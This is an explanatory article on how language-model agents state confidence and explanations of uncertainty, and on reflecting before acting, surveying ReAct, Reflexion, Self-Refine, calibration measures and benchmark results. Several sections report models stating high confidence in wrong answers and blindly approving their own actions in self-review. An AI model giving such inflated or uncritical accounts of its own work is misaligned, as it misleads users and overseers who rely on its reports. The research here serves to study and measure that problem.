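# How language-model agents revise actions after stating uncertainty

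## Language-model agents and reconsidering an action before taking it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps. The model reads a description of the situation, writes an action, and reads a new description after the program executes the action. These agents search the web, operate software and make bookings. Some of their actions are difficult or impossible to reverse, so developers have reason to catch mistakes before the program acts.

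One way to reconsider an action before taking it uses what the agent writes about its uncertainty. With each proposed action, the agent gives a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is (its stated confidence) and a short text on what it doubts or lacks (its explanation of uncertainty). When the number is low, the program returns the explanation to the model and asks for the action again, often several times, before executing anything. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) combined these steps into a single method, and later studies from 2026 test parts of it.

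### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe the loop in a form that most later work shares. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ. The choice depends on everything that came before, the context:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In ReAct, the model may also write a "thought", which is reasoning added to the context that has no effect on the outside world. The sequence of steps on one task is called the trajectory. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must include the trajectory in the model's input each time. The context window is the maximum length of that input, and many agents include only the last few steps to save space or money. The input also leaves out parts of the outside world. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that an agent can observe a system's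 database only through its tool calls.

The model writes its action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token i, and the program draws a token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so the same input gives the same action. Resampling (generating an action again) relies on higher temperatures, which let repeated calls produce different actions. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the first proposal and to 0.7 for revisions.

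How much the sampled actions vary depends on the model's token scores. Suppose a single token decides between two actions, and the model would pick them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and three samples all agree about two-thirds of the time.

One mistaken action can lead an agent to take others. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates six kinds of household task in text, with 140 test tasks in rooms that also occur in training and 134 in new rooms. Suppose an agent there has to clean a mug and put it in a cabinet. It goes to a countertop, where the observation lists a cup and a knife, and writes the action "take mug 1". The countertop holds no mug, so the simulator returns its standard line for a failed action, "Nothing happens". The command stays in the history, which is part of the input to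 the next model call. The agent then goes to the sink, tries to clean the mug, walks to the cabinet and tries to put the mug inside, all of which would be sensible if it held a mug.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) report in *Reflexion* that agents in failed ALFWorld trajectories commonly act as if they had an object they never picked up, and do not trace the failure back to that mistake. Yao and colleagues show a similar case, in which an agent misreads the contents of a sink and keeps issuing impossible commands. The bare failure message makes the problem worse. Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent without randomness tends to repeat the same failed action, and had their own agent generate alternatives whenever an action failed.

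Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a "spiral of hallucination" and model it with a simple formula. The probability that a trajectory has no critical error through step t equals the probability that it had none through step t−1, multiplied by the probability that action t is correct. If each action is correct 95% of the time, a 20-step trajectory has only a 36% chance of being free of error. The formula assumes that errors can't be repaired, so it fits a mistaken payment or file deletion better than a wrong turn in a simulated kitchen, which may waste only one step.

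### Reflection before execution

Reflection is a further model call in which the agent reconsiders a proposed action. When this happens before execution, it fits inside a single step. The program holds the action back while the model reads the history and its proposal and writes a new proposal, and only the final choice reaches the environment. In the mug example, pausing at the countertop would let the model reread the list of objects before the false command enters the history. However, nothing in the environment changes between proposal and revision, so the model has no new observation and must rely on its own explanation and the history, which it may have misread.

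Reflexion, a method from Shinn and colleagues, has an agent retry a task after failing. An evaluator scores the trajectory, the model writes a short lesson on what went wrong, and the program stores the lesson, resets the environment and starts again. In ALFWorld, the signal came from a simple rule that ended the trial if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. That count includes every task solved in any trial, so it isn't comparable to the success rate of an agent with one attempt. The result also depends on resetting the environment, which is possible in a simulator but not after a completed purchase. Developers still build on Reflexion, as in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026).

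The agent in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) follows the same order on small computer tasks. After a negative signal, such as a screen that did not change, it reflects and tries again. In preliminary tests, a model could repeat its mistake even with the correction in its prompt, so the program forces the corrected action and disables clicks that failed earlier.

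*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, revises a finished text. One model writes a draft, writes feedback on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. With GPT-4, the share of preferred dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. *Self-Refine* attributes the small gain in mathematics to the feedback step, where 94% of ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good". The gain exceeded five points when an outside source could tell whether the answer was wrong. Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback, scoring 43.2 compared with 31.2 on a task of reversing a text's sentiment.

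In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Earlier work had reported gains on the same data, but Huang and colleagues could reproduce them only by using the correct answers to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5 then reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions, because stopping at a correct answer kept the model from changing it to a wrong one. They attributed the declines to the models' inability to properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

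The same paper contains two checks for any claim that reflection helps. The first is whether reflection beats a simpler method that uses the same number of responses. A debate among copies of a model, with nine responses in all, solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, but a majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2%. The second is whether the initial prompt stated the full requirements. On a sentence-writing task from Self-Refine, revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

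Results since then are mixed. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that, averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six question sets where they ran it, while Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy on five of six.

Reflection before execution is what Huang and colleagues call intrinsic self-correction, because the model revises without external feedback on whether it was right. Unlike a model answering a mathematics question, an agent can change its action to one that gathers information, such as running a search or opening a drawer, and the next observation may then resolve its uncertainty.

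### Test environments and measures

Besides ALFWorld, three benchmarks recur in research on this method. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. A purchase counts as a success only if it earns full marks for product type, attributes, options and price. According to *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), AppWorld gives an agent nine everyday apps with 457 programming interfaces and the data of about a hundred simulated users, and grades the final state of the database, including any collateral damage. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets 100 expert-written research tasks in 22 fields, and a language model scores each report against a reference report. These scores are a matter of degree, so measures that need a clear success or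 failure do not apply directly.

Three such measures describe how good stated confidence is. An agent states a confidence at every step but succeeds or fails only once per task, so Zhang and colleagues first reduce each trajectory to its last, average or lowest confidence. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. This single value is 0.9 for five tasks, of which four succeed, and 0.7 for the other five, of which two succeed.

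Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the tasks by confidence and takes the average gap between mean confidence and success rate, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |success rateₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of tasks in group k, and N is the total number of tasks. The example gives 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.20, where a perfect score is 0.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, the four successes contribute 0.01 each and the one failure contributes 0.81. At 0.7, the two successes contribute 0.09 each and the three failures contribute 0.49 each. The total is 2.50, which divided by the ten cases gives a score of 0.25.

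AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures form 24 pairs. The success ranks higher in 12 of them, ties in 10 and ranks lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success has a higher confidence than every failure.

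The same ten outcomes with other confidences show how far the measures can part:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first five tasks, 0.7 on the rest | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 on the first five tasks, 0.4 on the rest | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten tasks | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

An agent that reports 0.6 confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, and has a slightly better Brier score than the original agent. But its confidence cannot be used to choose which tasks to reconsider, because it is the same for all of them. Choosing requires discrimination, which means that confidence tends to be higher for successes than for failures. Even a high AUROC over whole tasks does not show whether confidence drops at the step where the mistake occurs.

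### The argument for revising uncertain actions

The case for feeding an agent's uncertainty back to it rests on four premises.

1. Stated confidence is lower when an action is wrong. If the agent in the kitchen writes 0.95 next to "take mug 1", the program has no reason to pause. The feedback in Self-Refine that approved nearly every mathematical answer is a warning here.

2. The explanation names a gap that the agent can act on. "The observation lists no mug" points to searching elsewhere, whereas "I may have misunderstood the task" points nowhere in particular. The experience of Li and colleagues adds that a model can have the right correction in front of it and still repeat the error.

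3. Resampling yields a better action, and the program can recognise it. Several samples may all repeat the original mistake. If one of them is right, the program must still pick it out without knowing the correct answer.

4. The trigger, the rule that decides whether reflection starts, picks steps where revision helps more than it harms. This asks for more than low confidence on wrong actions. An agent may be unsure precisely where the task exceeds its abilities, and there a second attempt fails like the first. Meanwhile some correct actions also carry low confidence, and revision puts them at risk. In the ten-task example, a trigger that fires below a threshold of 0.8 selects five tasks, three of them failures and two of them successes. If revision rescues one of those failures and spoils one of those successes, the agent still completes six tasks out of ten, at the price of the extra model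 calls.

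## What agents say about their uncertainty and how reliable it is

The first premise is that an agent states lower confidence when its action is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this on whole tasks, by checking whether failed trajectories have lower confidence scores than successful ones. The results vary with the model, the kind of task and how researchers combine the scores from each step into one.

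### The elicitation instruction

Zhang and colleagues append the same instruction to the model's input at every step. After its reasoning and action, the agent must give a confidence level from 0.0 to 1.0 and then a non-empty explanation. The explanation has to cover what makes the agent confident, what concerns it has, what information might be missing or unclear, and which other actions it considered. In one sample from ALFWorld, an agent needs a bowl and a desk lamp. It examines a desk, gives a confidence of 0.65, and writes that it sees the bowl but no lamp, which might be in a closed container or somewhere else.

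A model writes each token based on the text before it. The number comes after the action and before the explanation, so it can reflect a doubt stated in the explanation only if that doubt already came up in the model's reasoning.

The instruction also doesn't specify what the number measures. A confidence of 0.8 could be the chance that the action is valid, that it brings the task closer to completion, or that the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses almost the same wording and interprets the number as the chance that the action brings the task closer to completion. Yet both studies compare the number with the outcome of the whole task, which is a different quantity. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per task, gets each one right 95% of the time, states 0.95 each time, and fails the task if any step is wrong. If its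 errors are independent, it completes about 60% of its tasks and looks badly overconfident. If its errors all fall in the same few tasks, it completes close to 95% and looks well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that calibrated steps do not imply calibrated trajectories, and that the gap depends on how strongly errors at different steps are correlated.

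A program could instead take the uncertainty from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for using the model's written statements. First, many of the strongest models run behind interfaces that don't provide these probabilities. Second, the probabilities reflect the wording more than the content, since a model can be nearly certain that the next word is "the" and still have its facts wrong. Third, a sentence such as "I am unsure about the specific date" suggests what the agent should check, whereas a probability of 0.45 does not.

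The third reason is the strongest, because doubts must be in words to be fed back to the agent. On accuracy, the evidence favours text only modestly. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran five models on 478 tasks that involve calling software tools over several turns, and compared scores based on token probabilities with the model's own assessment of the finished transcript. When they took the best score of each type for every model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.628 for token probabilities and 0.691 for self-assessment.

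Token probabilities were also erratic predictors of success. Of 240 combinations of score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that higher confidence was associated with failure. For one model on telephone-support tasks, averaging the probability of its actions over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228.

### Keeping doubts in the agent's history

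An agent's history normally contains only observations, actions and perhaps reasoning. In what Zhang and colleagues call uncertainty-aware memory, the program also stores the confidence and explanation from each step and includes them in the model's input at later steps. A shorter version stores the confidence number without the explanation, but their main experiments use the full version. The method adds text to the input but no model calls.

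One agent tried to take a mug from a countertop that had none. The next model call receives the command and the message "Nothing happens". If the agent's doubt was stored, the input might also contain the sentence "The observation lists a cup but no mug", which gives the agent a reason to look elsewhere instead of walking to the sink. No rule blocks any action, but Zhang and colleagues expect that earlier doubts in the input will make the model less likely to commit itself and more likely to gather information.

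By contrast, Oh and colleagues argue that an agent's stated confidence becomes inflated and less reliable as its history grows and fills with noisy observations.

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, stored doubts improved calibration considerably. These are their results for the confidence at the last step, on 140 tasks in each environment:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
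| ALFWorld, ordinary history | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.913 |
| ALFWorld, doubts in history | 0.109 | 0.220 | 0.963 |
| WebShop, ordinary history | 0.335 | 0.288 | 0.863 |
| WebShop, doubts in history | 0.185 | 0.245 | 0.865 |

On WebShop, the calibration error fell by almost half while the AUROC stayed the same, which shows that calibration can improve without an improvement in discrimination. It is unclear how Zhang and colleagues obtained the confidence results in their tables for the ordinary agent, because the prompt they print for it contains no instruction to report confidence.

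Matsnev repeated the comparison with agents that all received the elicitation instruction, so only the history differed. With GPT-5.1 on WebShop, storing the doubts cut the calibration error of the last confidence from 0.484 to 0.256, much as Zhang and colleagues had found. The error hardly changed with GLM-4.7 (0.459 to 0.448), and it rose with Qwen3.5-35B (0.523 to 0.562) and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp (0.451 to 0.583). In ALFWorld, the Brier score improved for GPT-5.1 and worsened for the other three. Because the effect reverses between models, it must depend on how each model uses the doubts, not just on their being in the input.

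### Doubts about the action, the facts and the request

A low number can have several causes, and they call for different responses. Oh and colleagues separate them in a formula for the uncertainty U of a whole trajectory:

U(trajectory) = U(request) + Σ [U(actionₜ) + U(observationₜ)]

The request term covers uncertainty about what the user wants. The action terms cover uncertainty about the agent's choices given what it has read, and the observation terms cover uncertainty about what the environment, its tools and the user send back. The sum holds exactly when U is entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. An agent's stated confidence doesn't follow this rule, but the division is still useful for sorting the agent's doubts.

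Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a shirt. If the agent has two suitable shirts in view and is unsure which fits the instruction better, its doubt is about which action to take. It already has the information it needs, so reconsidering may help. If it doesn't know whether a shirt is available in the right size, its doubt is about a fact, and it should open the product page. If the user never gave a size, the agent can't find it by reasoning or searching the shop, so it has to ask.

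Reflection before execution directly addresses only the first of these doubts. For the other two, it can at most replace the proposed action with a search or a question. Zhang and colleagues' instruction allows the agent to describe all three in its explanation, but the program uses a single number that combines them to determine whether the agent reflects.

### A separate score for the request

Matsnev tested whether it helps to add a second score to the agent's confidence in its action. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its request uncertainty, which is its estimate of how incompletely the user has specified the task, from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. A score of 0 means the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score is 0.5 or more,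 the agent must ask for clarification. It then states its confidence in the action as before, and the program keeps both scores and both explanations in the history.

The experiment covered five models and five sets of tasks, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, task set and method. Three sets were standard: WebShop, ALFWorld and REAL, which simulates 11 websites. Matsnev made the other two from WebShop and ALFWorld tasks by making half of them incomplete. Incomplete shopping instructions left out colours, materials and options, while incomplete household tasks left out either the object or the place to put it ("put a mug somewhere"). If the agent asked about an incomplete task, the program revealed the original goal and the agent carried on.

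Matsnev compared this method with two others that use only the confidence score, one without memory and one with it. Those agents could also ask for clarification. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned an incomplete task) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks it asked about):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | WebShop: confidence only | WebShop: with memory | WebShop: request score | ALFWorld: confidence only | ALFWorld: with memory | ALFWorld: request score |
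|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.538 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.176 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.355 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.383 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.168 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.722 |

The request score gave the best result in nine of the ten comparisons. In ALFWorld, it raised the average F1 over the five models from 0.39 to 0.68.

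These figures are less impressive when compared with the trivial rule of asking about every task, which has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Only GLM-4.7 had a higher F1 in WebShop, and only DeepSeek-v3.2-exp and GPT-OSS-120B did in ALFWorld. However, F1 somewhat undervalues agents that ask selectively. GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the incomplete household tasks, but 94% of its questions were justified, and it classified 76% of all tasks correctly, compared with 50% for asking every time.

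Some of the WebShop results are worse than guessing. The figures for DeepSeek-v3.2-exp with memory imply that it asked about 9 of the 50 incomplete instructions and 43 of the 50 complete ones. With the request score, it asked about 35 incomplete instructions and 29 complete ones. Matsnev doesn't explain why the agent with memory asked more often when the instructions were complete. A long list of requirements may give an agent more to be unsure about, because it has to find a product that meets all of them.

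It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from the second number, because the agents' prompts differed in other ways. Agents without the second number were told in one sentence to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. Those with it received the three-point scale, a paragraph urging them to be meticulous, and an instruction to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. Huang and colleagues found that a fuller initial prompt could remove the apparent benefit of revision, and fuller instructions might account for part of the benefit here. Testing agents that receive the same advice but give no score would show how much the score itself contributes.

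The best cut-off for asking also differed between models. In ALFWorld, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking.

Better questions did not reliably lead to more completed tasks, even though asking about an incomplete task revealed the full goal. The five models' average success rate on the modified WebShop tasks was 10.0% with confidence only and 10.3% with the request score. On the modified ALFWorld tasks, the average fell from 41.2% to 37.3%, mostly because DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's rate dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%.

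### Whether uncertainty prompts lower task success

Matsnev argues that each additional request for uncertainty detracts from the task, and calls this "capability dilution". The average success rate across all models and task sets was 28.6% with confidence only, 27.8% with memory and 27.0% with the request score. In tasks that only the simplest method solved, Matsnev often found that the agent with the request score wrote at length about whether the goal was complete, then gave only a perfunctory reason for its action.

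The averages are too close together to establish the claim. Each comes from about 2,500 runs, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 1.1 percentage points. Each 0.8-point step is smaller than that, and the total drop of 1.6 points is about one and a half standard errors. Differences of this size often arise by chance. Matsnev also ran no agent without a confidence instruction, so the experiment cannot show how much asking for confidence lowers the average.

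The individual results for GPT-5.1 are larger and do not follow the pattern:

| GPT-5.1, tasks completed | WebShop | ALFWorld | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 31.9% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| Confidence and doubts in memory | 41.8% | 68.5% | 30.4% |
| Request score added | 26.1% | 58.9% | 19.2% |

Keeping doubts in memory raised success by about ten points in two of the three environments, even though it made the prompt longer. Zhang and colleagues also measured slightly higher success with memory than without it. Adding the request score lowered success in all three environments, by 10 to 16 points. Each percentage comes from at most 100 runs, so a single ten-point difference could be chance, but three drops in the same direction are less likely to be. For this model, the request score and its long instruction seem to cause the harm, rather than uncertainty prompts in general. The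 requests in these standard tasks were already complete, so the effort spent judging them was wasted.

### Overconfidence

In Matsnev's experiment, GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate with every method and on every task set, and the calibration error of its last stated confidence ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. The other four models were also overconfident. Matsnev suggests that a model tends to justify an action it has just written. This explanation fits the elicitation instruction, which puts the action first.

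An overconfident model's confidence scores can still be useful if they rank successes above failures. The program only has to learn from past results how likely success is at each score for that model. GPT-5.1 was poorly calibrated but discriminated well in WebShop and ALFWorld, where the AUROC of its last confidence score was between 0.81 and 0.95. On REAL, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, depending on the method.

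The high values warrant some caution because they come from the last step. A successful ALFWorld trajectory ends with the action that completes the task, and the agent can usually see that it is about to finish. Many failed trajectories end because the agent runs out of steps, often while repeating itself. Low confidence at that point is accurate but comes too late to prevent the original mistake. Lin and colleagues also found that pooling confidence from all stages of a trajectory hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

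Longer reasoning does not remove overconfidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from early 2025 that write out long reasoning before they answer, using question answering rather than agent tasks. These models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew by considerably more. Thinking longer can't supply a fact that a model doesn't know, but it can produce more arguments for the model's guess. Mei and colleagues observed that longer reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

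They also had three models reread their reasoning in a fresh session and rate their answers again. A neutral request to reconsider slightly increased the average calibration error, while an explicit request to find flaws reduced it. When asked to find flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse. Models have changed since early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may no longer hold. Still, the wording of the request mattered, and Zhang and colleagues' instruction begins by asking what makes the agent confident.

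### Scores that measure the length of a trajectory

Multiplying an agent's stated confidences together tends to give longer trajectories lower scores, because the product shrinks with every factor below 1. Zhang and colleagues model the validity of a trajectory as a product of step probabilities, which suggests combining stated confidences this way. An agent in ALFWorld may state its confidence 50 times in one task. If it states 0.9 at every step, a success after 10 steps scores 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and a failure after 50 steps scores 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005. The success scores far higher, although the agent stated the same confidence every time.

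Matsnev tested how much this matters by replacing the stated confidences of GPT-5.1 with random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping the length of each trajectory. A second substitute score was simply 1 divided by the number of steps. The table gives the AUROC, with the range over the three methods:

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
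| Product of random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

In ALFWorld, random numbers distinguished failed trajectories from successful ones about as well as the agent's stated confidences, and the step count did better than either. Failed trajectories there are much longer than successful ones, and the product of the per-step values reflects that difference. In WebShop, the stated confidences added a little information beyond trajectory length.

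Matsnev's printed formula takes the T-th root of the product for a trajectory of T steps. That would cancel most of the effect of length, so it cannot have produced these results. The calibration errors suggest that the scores were plain products. For the simplest method in ALFWorld, the random scores had a calibration error of 0.565, close to the agent's success rate of 57.5%. This happens when almost every score is close to zero, as the product of dozens of random numbers is.

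The minimum has the same flaw in a weaker form, because a longer trajectory has more chances to include a low number. Suppose a success takes 16 steps, a failure takes 50, and every confidence score is random. Each of the 66 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the lowest falls in the failed trajectory with probability 50/66. The minimum would then have an AUROC of 0.76 without containing any information about the agent's doubts.

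These lengths are realistic for the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, whose baseline agent took about 16 steps on tasks that it and the full method both solved, with a limit of 50. Elsewhere they give an average of 26 steps for failures, and at that length chance alone would produce an AUROC of 0.62. For the minimum in ALFWorld, they report an AUROC of 0.667 for the ordinary agent and 0.807 with doubts in memory. Length alone could explain the first figure. The second is above both estimates, but perhaps not by much. The estimates are only a rough guide because real confidences are not independent random numbers, and nobody has repeated Matsnev's substitution for the minimum.

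Unlike the product, the average does not automatically fall as a trajectory gets longer, so it is a fairer test. In Matsnev's data for GPT-5.1, the average had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in WebShop and 0.64 to 0.76 in ALFWorld. Both ranges are clearly better than chance, but the ALFWorld range is clearly lower than the product's.

Lin and colleagues tested whether stated confidence predicts success better than a baseline that uses only the number of the current step. Across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline.

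### Results on customer-service tasks

Evidence from customer service tasks is weaker still. In τ²-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline, shop or telephone company, talking to a simulated user and changing records in a database. Oh and colleagues averaged the agent's stated confidence over all turns. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.575 on the shop tasks and 0.685 on the telephone tasks. For Kimi-K2.5, it was 0.523 and 0.580. Token probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence in two of these four cases and worse in the other two. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an AUROC for stated confidence of 0.485 on the airline tasks and 0.523 on the shop tasks. A random score reached 0.441 and 0.472 in the same test, so neither result is good evidence of any signal.

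Bouchard and Chauhan made self-assessment easier by having the model read the whole transcript up to its final action and judge once whether it had succeeded. Even so, AUROC ranged from 0.225 to 0.885 across models, tasks and two ways of asking, and calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.56. Self-assessment worked best on a set of general tool-calling tasks, where the probability the model gave to the answer "True" had an AUROC of at least 0.75 for every model. It worked worst on the airline tasks, but there are only 50 of them, so the individual airline figures are imprecise.

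A model that did well at a task did not necessarily judge its own work well. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but MiniMax-M3's confidence had an AUROC of 0.66, while Qwen3.5-9B's had an AUROC of 0.36. This means Qwen3.5-9B tended to be more confident when it failed than when it succeeded.

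## Feeding the explanation back to the agent

The second premise is that the agent's explanation identifies a gap the agent can act on. Zhang and colleagues call explanations necessary for their method, and in their examples, agents change course in line with the doubts they stated. It is harder to show that the explanation causes the improvement, because a second attempt alone can help.

### The reflection prompt

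When the stated confidence is below the threshold, the program sends the model a prompt with five parts, in this order:

1. The old confidence score and the agent's explanation, introduced as the "concerns" it mentioned.
2. A request to reconsider its reasoning in light of these concerns and provide a better response.
3. The full context, including the history.
4. The agent's previous response.
5. Instructions for a new response that addresses the concerns. It must contain updated reasoning, a new action, a new confidence score, and an account of how the agent dealt with its earlier concerns and what makes it more or less confident now.

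The elicitation instruction calls for reasons to be confident as well as doubts, but the first part of the reflection prompt labels everything the agent wrote as concerns.

The wording also implies that the first action needs replacing. It calls for a "better" response and then a "NEW" one, without mentioning that the model can repeat the old action. This may encourage agents to abandon correct actions. In one ALFWorld task, an agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. On reflection, it raised the possibility that the object was a pencil, went to a drawer instead, and ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can take the request to reflect as a sign that its first thought was wrong. As a possible remedy, they propose checking that the new plan is strictly better before the agent switches to it.

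For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a bare request to double-check. At every step, the agent had to review its proposed action and generate a new one only if it judged the first incorrect. The agent could keep its action but had nothing specific to check. They observe that such agents often approve their own action blindly or change a correct one.

Neither prompt normally gives the agent facts it could not already have read. The exception is when the agent's input contains only the last five steps. If its confidence is still too low after reflection, the program loads the complete history and has the agent reflect again with a longer prompt. This prompt tells the agent to search the history for anything relevant to its concerns, and warns that some of the history may not be useful. The agent can then check, for example, which cupboards it has already opened.

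### Finding a desk lamp

One ALFWorld task is to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. The agent begins by going to a desk that holds a bowl but no lamp. Zhang and colleagues list each action it first proposed and the action it took:

| Step | First proposal | Confidence | Action taken | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to desk 1 | 0.90 | go to desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | examine desk 1 | 0.80 | look | 0.90 |
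| 2 | look | 0.80 | examine desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | look | 0.80 | go to shelf 1 | 0.85 |
| 4 | go to desk 1 | 0.70 | examine shelf 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | go to shelf 3 | 0.80 | go to dresser 1 | 0.85 |
| 6 | go to desk 1 | 0.90 | go to desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 7 | take bowl 1 from desk 1 | 0.90 | take bowl 1 from desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 8 | go to dresser 1 | 0.90 | go to dresser 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | use desklamp 1 | 0.90 | use desklamp 1 | 0.90 |

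Reflection didn't help at steps 1 and 2. At step 1 it changed the action from examining the desk to looking around, and at step 2 it made the opposite change. The lamp wasn't there, so neither action could reveal it, yet the agent's confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.9 both times. A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore weak evidence that the new action is better.

At step 3, the agent again proposed to look around. It explained that it could see the bowl but not the lamp, that looking again was unlikely to help, and that it didn't know where the lamp was. One of the three new samples was still to examine the desk. The other two were to go to a side table and to go to a shelf, and the program chose the shelf.

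The next two reflections also changed the agent's actions. At step 4, the agent planned to return to the desk but examined another shelf instead. At step 5, it went to the dresser rather than a third shelf. The lamp was evidently there, because the agent then fetched the bowl, carried it back to the dresser and used the lamp.

The ordinary agent never left the desk. It picked up the bowl and put it back six times before reaching the 50-step limit.

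This example fits the premise, since the agent searched elsewhere after writing that the lamp was missing, but it does not show that the sentence caused the search. Three samples at a temperature of 0.7 might have included a trip to the shelf even without that sentence. Zhang and colleagues print the explanation only for step 3, so it is unclear whether the agent's doubts at steps 1 and 2 were vaguer or were useful but ignored.

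### Revising a research plan

For the tasks in DeepResearch Bench, Zhang and colleagues added reflection to the planning stage of an existing research system. A planner breaks the topic into search queries, which other agents carry out. In the modified system, the planner also gives its confidence and an explanation, and the confidence threshold is 0.95.

One task was to estimate the size of Japan's market for elderly consumers from 2020 to 2050. The first plan had four queries, all for a general search engine, and a confidence of 0.88. The planner named five concerns, and the revised plan contains a change for each:

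| Stated concern | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Official population projections may need more targeted queries | A query that names Japan's population institute and the United Nations, using academic search |
| The estimate needs both spending per person and population numbers | Separate queries for the two |
| Habits may change over 30 years | Queries for population by decade and for trends in consumer behaviour |
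| The plan may lack an analytical framework | An academic search for methods of calculating market size |
| The spending categories could be more detailed | Separate queries for clothing, food, housing and transport |

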